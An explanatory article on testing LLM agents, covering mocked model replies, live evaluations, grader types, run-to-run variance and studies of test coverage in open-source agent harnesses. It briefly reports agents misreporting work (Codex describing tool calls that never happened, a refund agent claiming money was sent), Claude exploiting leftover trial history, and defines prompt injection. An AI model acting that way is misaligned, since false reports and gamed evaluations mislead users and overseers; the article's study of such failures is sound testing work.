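# Testing LLM agents with programmatic tests and live evaluations

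## What is tested when an LLM agent is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that runs it in a loop, carries out the tool calls it generates and feeds the results back to it. Companies use agents to answer customers, search documents and write code.

An agent is part ordinary program and part model, and the two parts need different tests. Engineers testing a program usually assume that the same input gives the same output. Model output varies, so a test of an agent may pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the system, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

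Teams therefore use two methods. A programmatic test runs the agent's code without calling a live model. When the code needs a model reply, the test supplies one written or recorded beforehand, so the result is the same every time. A live evaluation runs the agent with the real model. Its results vary from run to run, and it takes time and costs money.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent harness, which is all the code around the model, builds a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

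A small refund agent for an online shop shows where code stops and the model starts. A customer writes that the $80 kettle in order A173 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent has one tool that looks up orders, one that fetches the refund policy and one that issues refunds. A typical run goes like this:

1. Code: the harness puts the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's message into a prompt.
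2. Model: the reply requests a lookup of order A173.
3. Code: the harness parses the request, checks that the tool exists, queries the order database and appends the result to the prompt.
4. Model: the reply requests the refund policy. It could also have been a question to the customer, or an immediate refund.
5. Code: the harness fetches the policy, which allows refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery.
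6. Model: the reply requests a refund of $80.
7. Code: the harness checks the request against whatever limits the developers have programmed, calls the payment service and records the refund.
8. Model: the reply is a message to the customer, with no tool call in it.
9. Code: the harness sends the message and ends the loop.

Developers can sometimes choose whether to enforce a rule in a tool's code or only state it in writing for the model. *τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a benchmark of simulated customer service, does both. For example, its tools return an error if a call uses a payment method missing from the customer's profile, regardless of what the model wrote. But baggage allowances for the benchmark's airline appear only in a written policy, and the agent has to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for. Similarly, if the shop's $100 limit is in the refund tool,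 a programmatic test can check that the tool enforces it, but if the limit is only in the prompt, a team needs live evaluations to find out how often the model follows it.

Faults in the code around the model can be mundane. When Codex first supported tools that connect through MCP, a shared protocol, a bug made the harness list them in an inconsistent order. Bolin explains that this forced OpenAI's servers to redo computation they could have reused, because they can reuse it only when the beginning of a prompt exactly matches an earlier one. A test that builds the same prompt twice and compares the results could catch such a bug without calling a model.

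### What each method runs

An engineer writes a programmatic test for the refund agent by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns a fixed reply. The reply might contain a request for a $5,000 refund, a reference to an order that does not exist, or broken formatting. The test then checks how the harness handles it. This makes rare and dangerous cases easy to test, because nobody has to wait for the real model to produce them.

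A test with a scripted reply doesn't measure how often the real model would request $5,000. The reply is an assumption about the model, and it stays the same when circumstances change. If a developer rewrites the description of the refund tool, for example, a real model might start picking that tool too early, but the stand-in would still return the old reply. Huo and colleagues write that the testing infrastructure for agents still needs stand-ins that capture this effect of tool descriptions.

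A live evaluation also needs an evaluation harness, the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent on them, records what happens and scores it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines many of the usual terms. A trial is one attempt by the agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, the refund agent may write "your money is on its way" when there is no refund in the payment system. A grader is whatever scores the trial.

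A live evaluation uses the real model, but the environment may be artificial. Most teams would test the refund agent on a made-up order database, sometimes with a second model playing the customer. An open-internet evaluation is a live evaluation in which the agent can act on real websites or services.

Programmatic tests and live evaluations can both guard against regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. A team stores one version's results as a baseline and compares the next version's results with them. The team may also add a gate, a rule that blocks a code change or release when a result falls below a set level.

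### Who answers and who grades

Tests of an LLM agent differ in whether a real model answers during the run and in whether code, a model or a person grades the result. People often confuse these two distinctions, perhaps because "automated test" can describe either. The table shows one test of the refund agent for each possible combination. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader.

| | Code grader | LLM judge | Human grader |
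|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic test | A scripted reply requests a $5,000 refund; an assertion confirms that the harness blocks the payment. | Not possible: the judge is itself a live model, so the result might not repeat. | A scripted reply requests an $80 refund; a reviewer checks that the staff approval screen shows the right order and amount. |
| Live evaluation | The real model handles the broken kettle; a database query confirms exactly one refund of $80 on order A173. | The real model turns down a late claim; a judge scores how clearly the reply explains the refusal. | The real model handles twenty disputed claims; a support supervisor marks each decision right or wrong. |

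The lower left cell causes the most confusion. A database query always returns the same verdict for the same database, so the grading is repeatable, but the run that produced the database is not. In one trial the model looks up the policy and refunds $80, and in the next it hands the case to a human colleague, so the same query passes the first trial and fails the second. Anthropic lists "fully reproducible" among the advantages of automated evaluations. That is true of the grading code but not of the scores, because agent behaviour varies between runs, as Anthropic warns in the same guide.

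Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between identically configured runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which unit tests determine whether a fix works. Three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two sampling settings, attempted every issue ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. Although the graders were fixed code, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

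Differences of that size matter for gates and for comparisons between systems. The median standard deviation across the configurations was 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If scores are normally distributed, a gate that blocks any drop of 2 points or more would block an unchanged agent about one time in six. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, but a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300 and nobody had repeated the run.

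### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the best-known source. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a simplified refund agent with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks for clarification with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. At T = 0.5, the probability of a lookup rises to 0.869. The other three steps remain possible, and drawing one of them can change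 the rest of the run.

In a deployed agent, many differences between runs arise before the model starts writing its answer. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, asked a working agent 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each, and compared the runs pairwise. Among the 8,092 pairs whose answers differed in substance, they traced 43.9% to the search stage. The number of searches the agent launched in its first round accounted for 20.1% by itself. In just 18.0%, the two runs searched alike and differed only in the text of the answer.

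The model provider is another source of variation, because it can update a model or change the system that serves it without any change to the customer's code. The tools and the environment can also change. In the refund agent's case, the payment service may time out, a colleague may edit the policy, or the 30-day refund window may close between runs. The harness can add variation through retries, timeouts and whatever it retrieves from memory into the prompt. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying these inputs, because otherwise a repeated run is a different experiment.

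At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token and draws nothing at random. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that this does not make a run repeatable, although evaluation setups, LLM-judge workflows and regression suites all rely on the assumption that it does.

The reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects the output users see. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The numerical routines add in a different order for different batch sizes, which very slightly shifts the scores the model gives to possible next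 tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may change too.

The company sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26 seconds for the same work. Teams that run a model on their own servers can choose the slower, repeatable version, but customers of a commercial service usually cannot control how it processes their requests.

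A small difference in wording, such as "Queens" instead of "New York City", hardly matters in a chat, but a difference that small can lead an agent to fail a task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one coding agent at temperature zero, on a request to change how a class called Paginator works in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread between runs in any of the six pairings of model and harness they tested.

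Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent under test. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the issues in one harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A team that deploys at the recommended setting and tests at zero would be testing a worse agent than the one its users get. Some models no longer offer the option. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the sampling parameters as removed on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

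### Three kinds of grader

Code graders compare strings, run unit tests, query databases or check which tools the agent called. They are fast and cheap to run, and an engineer can see why a check failed. However, they reject good work that takes a form nobody anticipated. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991… marked 96.12 wrong. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

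Tests that compare an agent's wording with a stored answer are especially fragile. When Gupta and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question, similarity in meaning averaged 0.90 on one standard measure, while overlap in wording was 0.49 on another. A string comparison would flag many changes that no customer would notice.

Code graders also pass bad work when the fault is in something they don't check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their benchmark might return an item without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still pass, because the database ends in the correct state.

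An LLM judge can handle free text and matters of degree, such as how clear a refusal was. It costs more than code, and its verdicts can vary. Teams have to compare those verdicts with human ones before relying on them, but they don't always do so. Gupta and colleagues, for example, list as a limitation that they never validated their judge against human ratings. Anthropic advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each quality being graded.

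Teams calibrate the judges against human graders, particularly where the task needs expertise. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, so a team can seldom have them grade every change.

One task can have several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund case, one code check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and another confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded at most $100. There is also a limit of ten turns, and an LLM judge scores empathy and clarity. Anthropic's guide recommends using code wherever it is sufficient, but warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. This advice has a limit, because the refund agent must verify the customer's identity before it pays, even though it hardly matters whether it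 reads the shop's policy or the customer's order first.

### One success or every success

When results vary, "does the agent pass?" has no single answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates success on one attempt from success with retries and from success on every attempt. Suppose the refund agent handles a given task correctly with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails all k of them is (1 − p)^k. At least one success is the only alternative to failing them all, so

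pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance that all k trials succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can discard two bad drafts of a function may care about pass@k. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent gets one attempt with each customer, who expects it to succeed.

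Because p isn't known exactly, evaluators estimate pass^k and pass@k from n trials with c successes. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). If the refund agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the estimates for k = 3 are 35/120 (29%) for pass^k and 119/120 (99%) for pass@k.

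The short formulas work for a single task but not for a benchmark average, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. The formulas would then give a pass^3 of 12.5% and a pass@3 of 87.5%, although both are actually 50%. In one of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues per attempt. Putting that average into the formulas gives a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%, while the task-by-task estimates were 15.5% and 52.9%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k and pass@k for each task and then average the results.

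The documentation agent that Gupta and colleagues studied has a similar gap. It found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. Models with similar best scores can also differ in how consistent they are. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run of three, but Qwen's results varied too much between runs for that score to be reliable.

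Trials also need to be independent, so evaluators start each one from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Trials that all run short of memory on the same machine are not independent either, because they fail for a shared reason.

### Reliability, cost and realism

Reliability of the result is one of three criteria for comparing ways of testing. It means how far a team can trust a pass or a fail, which depends on whether the test would give the same result again and whether the grader was right. This is a property of the test, unlike the reliability of the agent, which pass^k measures. A programmatic test gives the same result each time, while a live evaluation needs many trials to come close to that. A faulty grader can make either kind of test give wrong results.

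Testing an agent requires model fees, computing time and people's time to write tasks, check graders and read transcripts. Live evaluations cost more when a team wants greater precision. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 full runs per agent at the median level of noise, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 36 runs come to 18,000 trials per agent. Their study's 60,000 trials used 25.58 billion tokens.

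Realism is how closely a test resembles the agent's actual use. Anthropic warns that evaluations can create false confidence when they do not match what users do, and Huo and colleagues note that end-to-end testing of an agent typically requires realistic inputs and a system close to the deployed one. Making a test more realistic often makes it less reliable. A frozen clock and an invented order database make the refund agent's results easier to repeat, but they also remove the late deliveries, half-edited policies and payment failures that the agent will encounter in the shop.

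## Ten open-source agents and the code their tests leave unchecked

A programmatic test can only find faults in code it runs. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and measured how much of their code the tests run. It looked most closely at the code that processes model output, since that code must handle whatever the model writes.

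### Finding the code that depends on the model

A bare agent loop in Python shows what they were looking for:

```python
def run_agent(model, tools, messages):
    log("run started")
    while True:
        reply = model.ask(messages)
        messages.append(reply)
        if not reply.tool_calls:
            return reply.text
        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            tool = tools[call.name]
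            args = json.loads(call.arguments)
            messages.append(tool(**args))
```

The log line works the same way whatever the model replies. The lines after `model.ask` depend on the reply. Some use a value from it, such as a tool name (a data dependence). Others run only if the reply takes a certain form (a control dependence). For example, the `return` line runs only when the reply contains no tool call.

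Xiong and colleagues count harness code with either dependence as model-dependent, even when it is several steps removed. If one function stores the tool's name and a function in another file reads it later, the second function depends on the model too. Their analysis program marks every call to a model and follows the reply through assignments, function calls and return values until it finds no more dependent code. On average, it identified 22% of an agent's lines as model-dependent but 32% of its branches, which are the possible outcomes of decisions such as the `if` above, so model-dependent code has more branches per line than the rest.

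Each of the ten agents had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a release in the previous 18 months and a test suite that the researchers could run. The smallest, SWE-agent, has about 13,000 lines of code, and the largest, the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw, has 851,000.

### Coverage and mutation scores

Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during them. A test in which the model replies with plain text would run the `if` line in the loop above, but only one of its two outcomes would occur, and the tool calls would never run.

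Code counts as covered when a test runs it, even if the test ignores the result. Mutation testing measures how well the tests check the code. A program makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught. Suppose the refund tool blocks a payment when `amount > 100`. Tests with refunds of $80 and $5,000 cover both outcomes, but they would still pass if the line read `amount >= 100`. Only a test with a refund of exactly $100 would catch that mutant.

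On average, the ten test suites covered 44% of model-dependent lines and 41% of model-dependent branches, and caught 34% of the mutants. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' results for each agent's model-dependent code.

| Agent | Use | Tests | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 75 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 47 | 11% | 11% | 4% |
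| PR-Agent | Code review | 478 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| Browser Use | Browser automation | 869 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 90 | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Aider | Interactive coding | 489 | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 2,646 | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | General-purpose | 2,352 | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Roo Code | Interactive coding | 549 | 68% | 62% | 61% |
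| Kimi Code | Interactive coding | 595 | 93% | 83% | 71% |

The averages give every project equal weight, so RD-Agent and GPT Researcher, which have few tests, pull them down. In five of the ten projects, the tests cover more than half of the model-dependent lines. In eight, they cover a smaller share of those lines than of the project's lines overall. The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage. OpenHands has more than four times as many tests as Kimi Code and a codebase of similar size, but its tests cover far less.

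About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% ran during the tests without making any of them fail, so a team that looked only at coverage would count that code as tested.

Two annotators sorted 700 decisions, randomly sampled from the model-dependent code, by purpose to find out which kinds go untested. Existing tests produced every outcome for about a quarter of the decisions, some outcomes for another quarter and none for half. Decisions about tool calls were most often fully covered, at 38%. The share was 18% for both error recovery and the handling of tool results, and lowest, at 14%, for orchestration, the code that directs the sequence of steps and agents.

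Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because each tool has a written list of permitted arguments, which a programmer can use to write valid and invalid examples. Testing error-recovery code often requires a history of earlier steps. To test what the refund agent does when the payment service times out for the third time, a programmer has to build a run with an order lookup, a refund request and two earlier timeouts, all in the harness's format.

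### Replacing the model with a scripted reply

Programmers call a stand-in for a real component a mock. Pydantic's *Unit testing*, a guide for the agent framework Pydantic AI, shows how to mock the model in a weather agent. The agent has one tool, which looks up past weather if the requested date is in the past and a forecast otherwise. The test goes like this:

1. A setting blocks all requests to real models, so a mistake in the test can't call one by accident.
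2. The test swaps the agent's model for a mock called TestModel. The application's own code stays the same.
3. The test asks about the weather in London on 28 November 2024. TestModel replies with a call to the weather tool, and the harness runs the tool on a fake weather service and returns the result.
4. TestModel replies with a text summary of the result, which ends the loop.
5. The test checks that the database holds the expected forecast, and that the messages between harness and model contain the expected tool call and result.

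TestModel ignores the question and requests the weather for a location called "a" on 1 January 2024, because those values are fixed in its code. That date is in the past, so the test never reaches the code that fetches a forecast. Pydantic points this out and offers a second mock, FunctionModel, whose replies come from a function the programmer writes. In the guide's example, the function copies the date from the question, so a test that asks about 2032 runs the forecast code.

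Mocks can also imitate a longer exchange. *Unit testing*, from LangChain, another agent framework, describes a fake model that returns scripted text, tool calls and errors, one per call. Another LangChain mock records everything the harness sends it, so a test can check what the real model would have received.

All ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues are tested extensively with mocks, so mocking alone does not explain why coverage varies. The researchers attribute Kimi Code's high coverage to shared test tools. Its developers have helper functions that build correctly formed model replies, fake models that play through whole exchanges, and small local servers that imitate the model provider. They can change one detail of a test and let these tools supply the rest. OpenClaw's mocks are more ad hoc, so its developers often have to set up a valid situation from scratch. This explanation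 comes from reading the two test suites. Kimi Code is also a fifth of OpenClaw's size and runs a single agent, while OpenClaw coordinates several, and either difference might make Kimi Code easier to test.

### A tool call that cannot work

Suppose the model in the refund agent requests a tool called `cancel_order`, which does not exist. In the loop at the start of this section, `tools[call.name]` would raise an error, the run would stop and the customer would get no answer. The developers decide that the harness should instead tell the model about the mistake and let it continue. They write this test:

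```python
def test_unknown_tool():
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("cancel_order", '{"order": "A173"}'),
        text("A colleague will look at your case."),
    ])
    shop = FakeShop()
    run_agent(model, shop.tools, ["My kettle arrived broken."])

    assert len(model.requests) == 2
    assert "no tool named cancel_order" in str(model.requests[1][-1])
    assert shop.refunds == []
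```

The mock model gives two replies, a call to a tool that doesn't exist and a closing message. The test asserts that the harness called the model again after the bad call, that the last message it sent named the missing tool, and that no money moved. The original loop fails this test, but passes once the developers make it check that the tool exists and send the model an error message if it doesn't.

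A second test can replace the first reply with a call to the real refund tool whose arguments are `{"order": "A173", "amount": 80`. The harness expects arguments in the JSON text format, and the missing closing brace makes `json.loads` raise an error. A third test can script the same broken call twenty times and check that the harness stops after, say, three attempts and passes the case to a person.

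Bug reports show why the limit on attempts matters. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examines 255 bugs that appear only when a particular model reply meets a harness that handles it badly. They came from two coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI, and made up 8.4% of the 3,037 actively discussed bug reports that the researchers classified. In 62 of the 255, the model called a real tool with an argument that the tool or harness could not handle. Of these, 19 ended in a crash, 19 in a loop of repeated attempts, and 14 in a raw error message. LangChain usually crashed. Gemini CLI often passes the error back to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops. A harness that lets the model correct itself therefore also needs a test that the attempts eventually stop.

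Names that don't exist were rarer, with 11 reports, six of which ended in a crash. When developers fixed bad arguments in the harness, they commonly added a check before the tool runs. For instance, Gemini CLI's file-reading tool now rejects a call with no path.

The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 reports, was a wrong result with no error. In one, Codex described starting a development server, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request, although the harness recorded no such tool calls. A programmer can script a false claim like this but has no general way to recognise one in code. In another silent fault, Codex overwrote the user's edits. When a user proposed fixing this in the harness, an OpenAI developer replied that it "needs to be addressed at the model level".

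### Generating tests with HarnessTester

Writing realistic scripts for thousands of decisions is slow, so Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to automate it. The tool finds model-dependent code that the existing tests miss and uses a language model, GPT-5-mini in their experiments, to write tests that reach it. It then measures what is still uncovered and repeats the process.

The prompts contain rules for keeping the tests realistic. For example, mock replies must have the form the harness expects, and the test must first build any history the target code needs. The researchers call such requirements contracts. The language model can also look up definitions in the agent's code. If the target function takes an `Action` object, the model requests the definition of `Action` and uses it to build a valid object with the required fields.

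HarnessTester raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 26 percentage points in two hours per project. Without the rules and the lookup, the gain was about half as large. Mutation score gains varied widely. SWE-agent's score rose by 43 points, while OpenClaw's rose by only 0.39 because it had 46,967 mutants, of which the new tests caught an additional 185.

Mutants are artificial faults, so the researchers also collected 250 real bugs that developers had fixed in the ten projects and that each project's own tests had missed at the time. A generated test counted as finding a bug if it failed on the old version, passed on the repaired one, and a manual check confirmed that it exposed the same fault. HarnessTester found 43 of the 250. The best existing test generators, CoverUp for Python and Qodo Cover for TypeScript, together found two. HarnessTester without its rules and lookup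 found 15, which suggests that realistic set-ups accounted for much of the difference.

HarnessTester still missed 207 of the bugs (83%), even though the researchers had specified which functions or classes contained them. A team looking for unknown bugs has neither this information nor a repaired version to compare with.

Seven more of its tests failed on the old version and passed on the new one but were false alarms, typically because the script was unrealistic. One test left a required field out of a tool call and required the harness to fill it in, which the harness's developers had never promised. Human test writers can also write unrealistic scripts, and these can hide bugs as well as raise false alarms. If every scripted reply is well formed, a test suite can pass for years without covering the malformed replies that real models produce.

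The researchers then ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from the latest version of each agent's code and inspected every failing test by hand. They identified 122 bugs, 34 already known and 88 new. Of the new bugs, 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77. Model fees came to $82, or about 67 cents per bug. That excludes the time people spent inspecting failures, and the paper doesn't report how many failures they dismissed.

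One of the new bugs leaked secrets in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use saves a history of its actions to a file and is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders first. The code that did this handled text, dictionaries and lists, but left a list inside another list unchanged. The generated test put the invented secret `token-123` in the tool argument `[["token-123"]]`, saved the history and found the secret in the file. Browser Use's developers have since fixed the bug by making the code search nested lists at every depth.

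This bug also shows that tests can reach full coverage and still miss a fault. For each item in a list, the faulty function masked text, searched dictionaries and left anything else alone. A test with a list containing a password, a dictionary and the number 7 would run all three branches and pass. Mutation testing could miss the bug too, because it changes existing code, and the fault was a missing case.

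### Traces and half-scripted runs

Mocks can also set up a situation for a real model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services combine mocks with traces, a kind of transcript. Their tests check the trace for the right tool calls and ignore the wording of the agent's answer, so the engineers can run one test in several languages by translating only the customer's message.

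One of their examples is an assistant for drivers. The test begins with a scripted conversation in which the assistant asks permission to diagnose the car, looks up the vehicle and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The customer then asks for winter tyres, and the test switches to the real model. The test passes if the trace contains a booking for the right appointment with the reason "install winter tires". Since a real model chooses the final steps, this is a live evaluation with a scripted opening. With the script, the team doesn't have to wait for the model to reach the situation they want to test.

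Kohl and colleagues recommend many cheap tests of single components, fewer tests of how components interact, and fewer still of the whole agent. Each set of tests runs only if the previous set passes, so a broken tool stops the process before anyone pays for a long live run. They warn that a test of interactions reveals little if every component is a mock.

Their tests covered 96% of the driver assistant's code, but that code has only 136 statements. The smallest agent in the table has about 13,000 lines. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. For instance, they report faster diagnosis of failures but have not compared teams that use the method with teams that don't.

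### What other agent projects test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference for the parts that are easy to test. Across 39 frameworks and 439 applications, more than 70% of testing effort went to predictable components such as tools and workflows. Under 5% went to the part where the model plans. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests, so a developer who changes a prompt will seldom have a test that shows the effect.

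*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent count. It reviewed 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026 and found conventional tests in 87% of them, tests related to security or safety in 61%, and some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial exercise in half. The study recorded whether such tests were present in the repository but did not measure how well they worked. Browser Use, for example, has tests that check whether it filters sensitive values out of the results of its actions, yet HarnessTester found secrets in the agent's saved history.

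Only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. A programmatic test can check that the refund tool blocks a payment requested this way, but only a live evaluation can measure how often the real model follows the planted instructions.

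## A food-ordering agent tested layer by layer without a model

If a test suite reports only one pass rate, a drop shows that something broke but not where. Lumivate, whose agent takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia, divides the agent's code into layers and keeps separate pass rates for them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe the method in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* and report what happened when they broke the layers one at a time. All three work at Lumivate, so they are assessing their own company's system.

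The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions about the products and places the order once the customer confirms it. A model handles the conversation, but ordinary code does much of the processing before and after each reply. The layer tests cover only that code.

### Layers, slices and cases

Lumivate calls a group of tests for one part of the agent a slice. The 23 slices contain 238 cases.

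| Part of the agent | What its code does | Slices | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the message | Matches words to menu items and detects what the customer wants | 3 | 84 |
| Tool routing | Selects the tool for a request | 1 | 0 |
| Planning | Splits a request into sub-goals, applies constraints and decides when to escalate | 3 | 32 |
| Safety, knowledge and memory | Recalculates prices, blocks allergens, answers common questions and recalls earlier information | 7 | 23 |
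| Shared services | Builds the prompt, rewrites the customer's wording and screens out suspicious or off-topic messages | 8 | 86 |
| Older end-to-end tests | Check the agent as a whole | 1 | 13 |

The 225 cases outside the end-to-end slice call a layer's code directly with a fixed input, so they need neither a model nor scripted replies. The check on repricing is typical. After the model has filled a cart, the server recalculates the prices, and the test compares the result with stored values. Suppose the model has put two coffees in the cart at $1.00 each, although the price list has them at $1.80, along with a cake that the café doesn't sell. In simplified form, the test would be:

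```python
result = reprice(cart, price_list)
assert result.total_cents == 360
assert result.rejected_skus == ["cake"]
```

A SKU is a product code. The case passes if the server arrives at a total of 360 cents and rejects only the cake.

### The locked baseline

For each slice, the baseline stores the number of cases, the number that passed, the pass rate and the names of any that failed. Every case currently passes. When an engineer proposes a change, the harness reruns the layer tests and compares each slice with its baseline. The gate blocks the change if any slice's pass rate has fallen.

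The tool-routing slice and three slices on memory and personalisation have no cases. An overall pass rate usually doesn't show such gaps, because it averages only the cases that exist. A team could delete the eight cases on repricing and rejected products, pass the remaining 230 and still report 100%. Lumivate's harness therefore records no pass rate for an empty slice and lists it as uncovered on every run. If a slice loses all its cases, the gate treats that as a failure.

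However, a slice that was already uncovered does not block anything, and a slice needs only one case to count as covered. The slice for language and region settings has only one case, which Zhang and colleagues flag as too few.

### Seven deliberate faults

To test whether slices help locate a fault, the researchers replaced one function at a time with a broken version and reran the suite. The table gives their results as percentages and as case counts calculated from those percentages.

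| Fault | Cases in matching slice | Failures there | Fall in slice (points) | Failures elsewhere | Overall fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic check never rejects | 11 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Intent detection returns nothing | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Agent never escalates | 16 | 8 | 50 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Defence scan allows everything | 19 | 12 | 63 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Rewriter leaves wording unchanged | 15 | 12 | 80 | 2 | 5.9 |
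| Planner produces no sub-goals | 11 | 10 | 91 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Menu matching finds nothing | 21 | 20 | 95 | 43 | 26.5 |

The defence scan, which screens out suspicious messages, is tested by only 19 of the suite's 238 cases, so disabling it lowers the pass rate on those cases far more than the overall rate. Twelve of the 19 fail, which is 63% of them but only 5% of the suite. Even if all 19 failed, the overall rate would drop by just 8 points.

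Zhang and colleagues call this masking. They argue that someone who watched only the overall rate could dismiss the six smaller falls, of 1.7 to 5.9 points, as noise. (The paper's conclusion gives a range of 3 to 8 points, which does not match its results table.) Masking is a danger in live evaluations, where the score of an unchanged agent can easily move by 2 points between runs. It matters less in this suite because an unchanged agent passes all 238 cases every time. A rule that blocked any fall in the overall rate would therefore also have stopped all seven faults. Slices are still useful here because they help the engineer find the cause.

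The researchers acknowledge that part of the result is true by construction, because engineers wrote the defence cases to fail when the defence scan doesn't work. They could not know in advance how far the failures would spread. In five of the seven experiments, the matching slice fell furthest of the 19 slices that have cases, and in the other two it fell second furthest. The menu-matching experiment affected nine slices because many other layers use that layer's output. An engineer who sees failures spread that widely can suspect a layer that others depend on.

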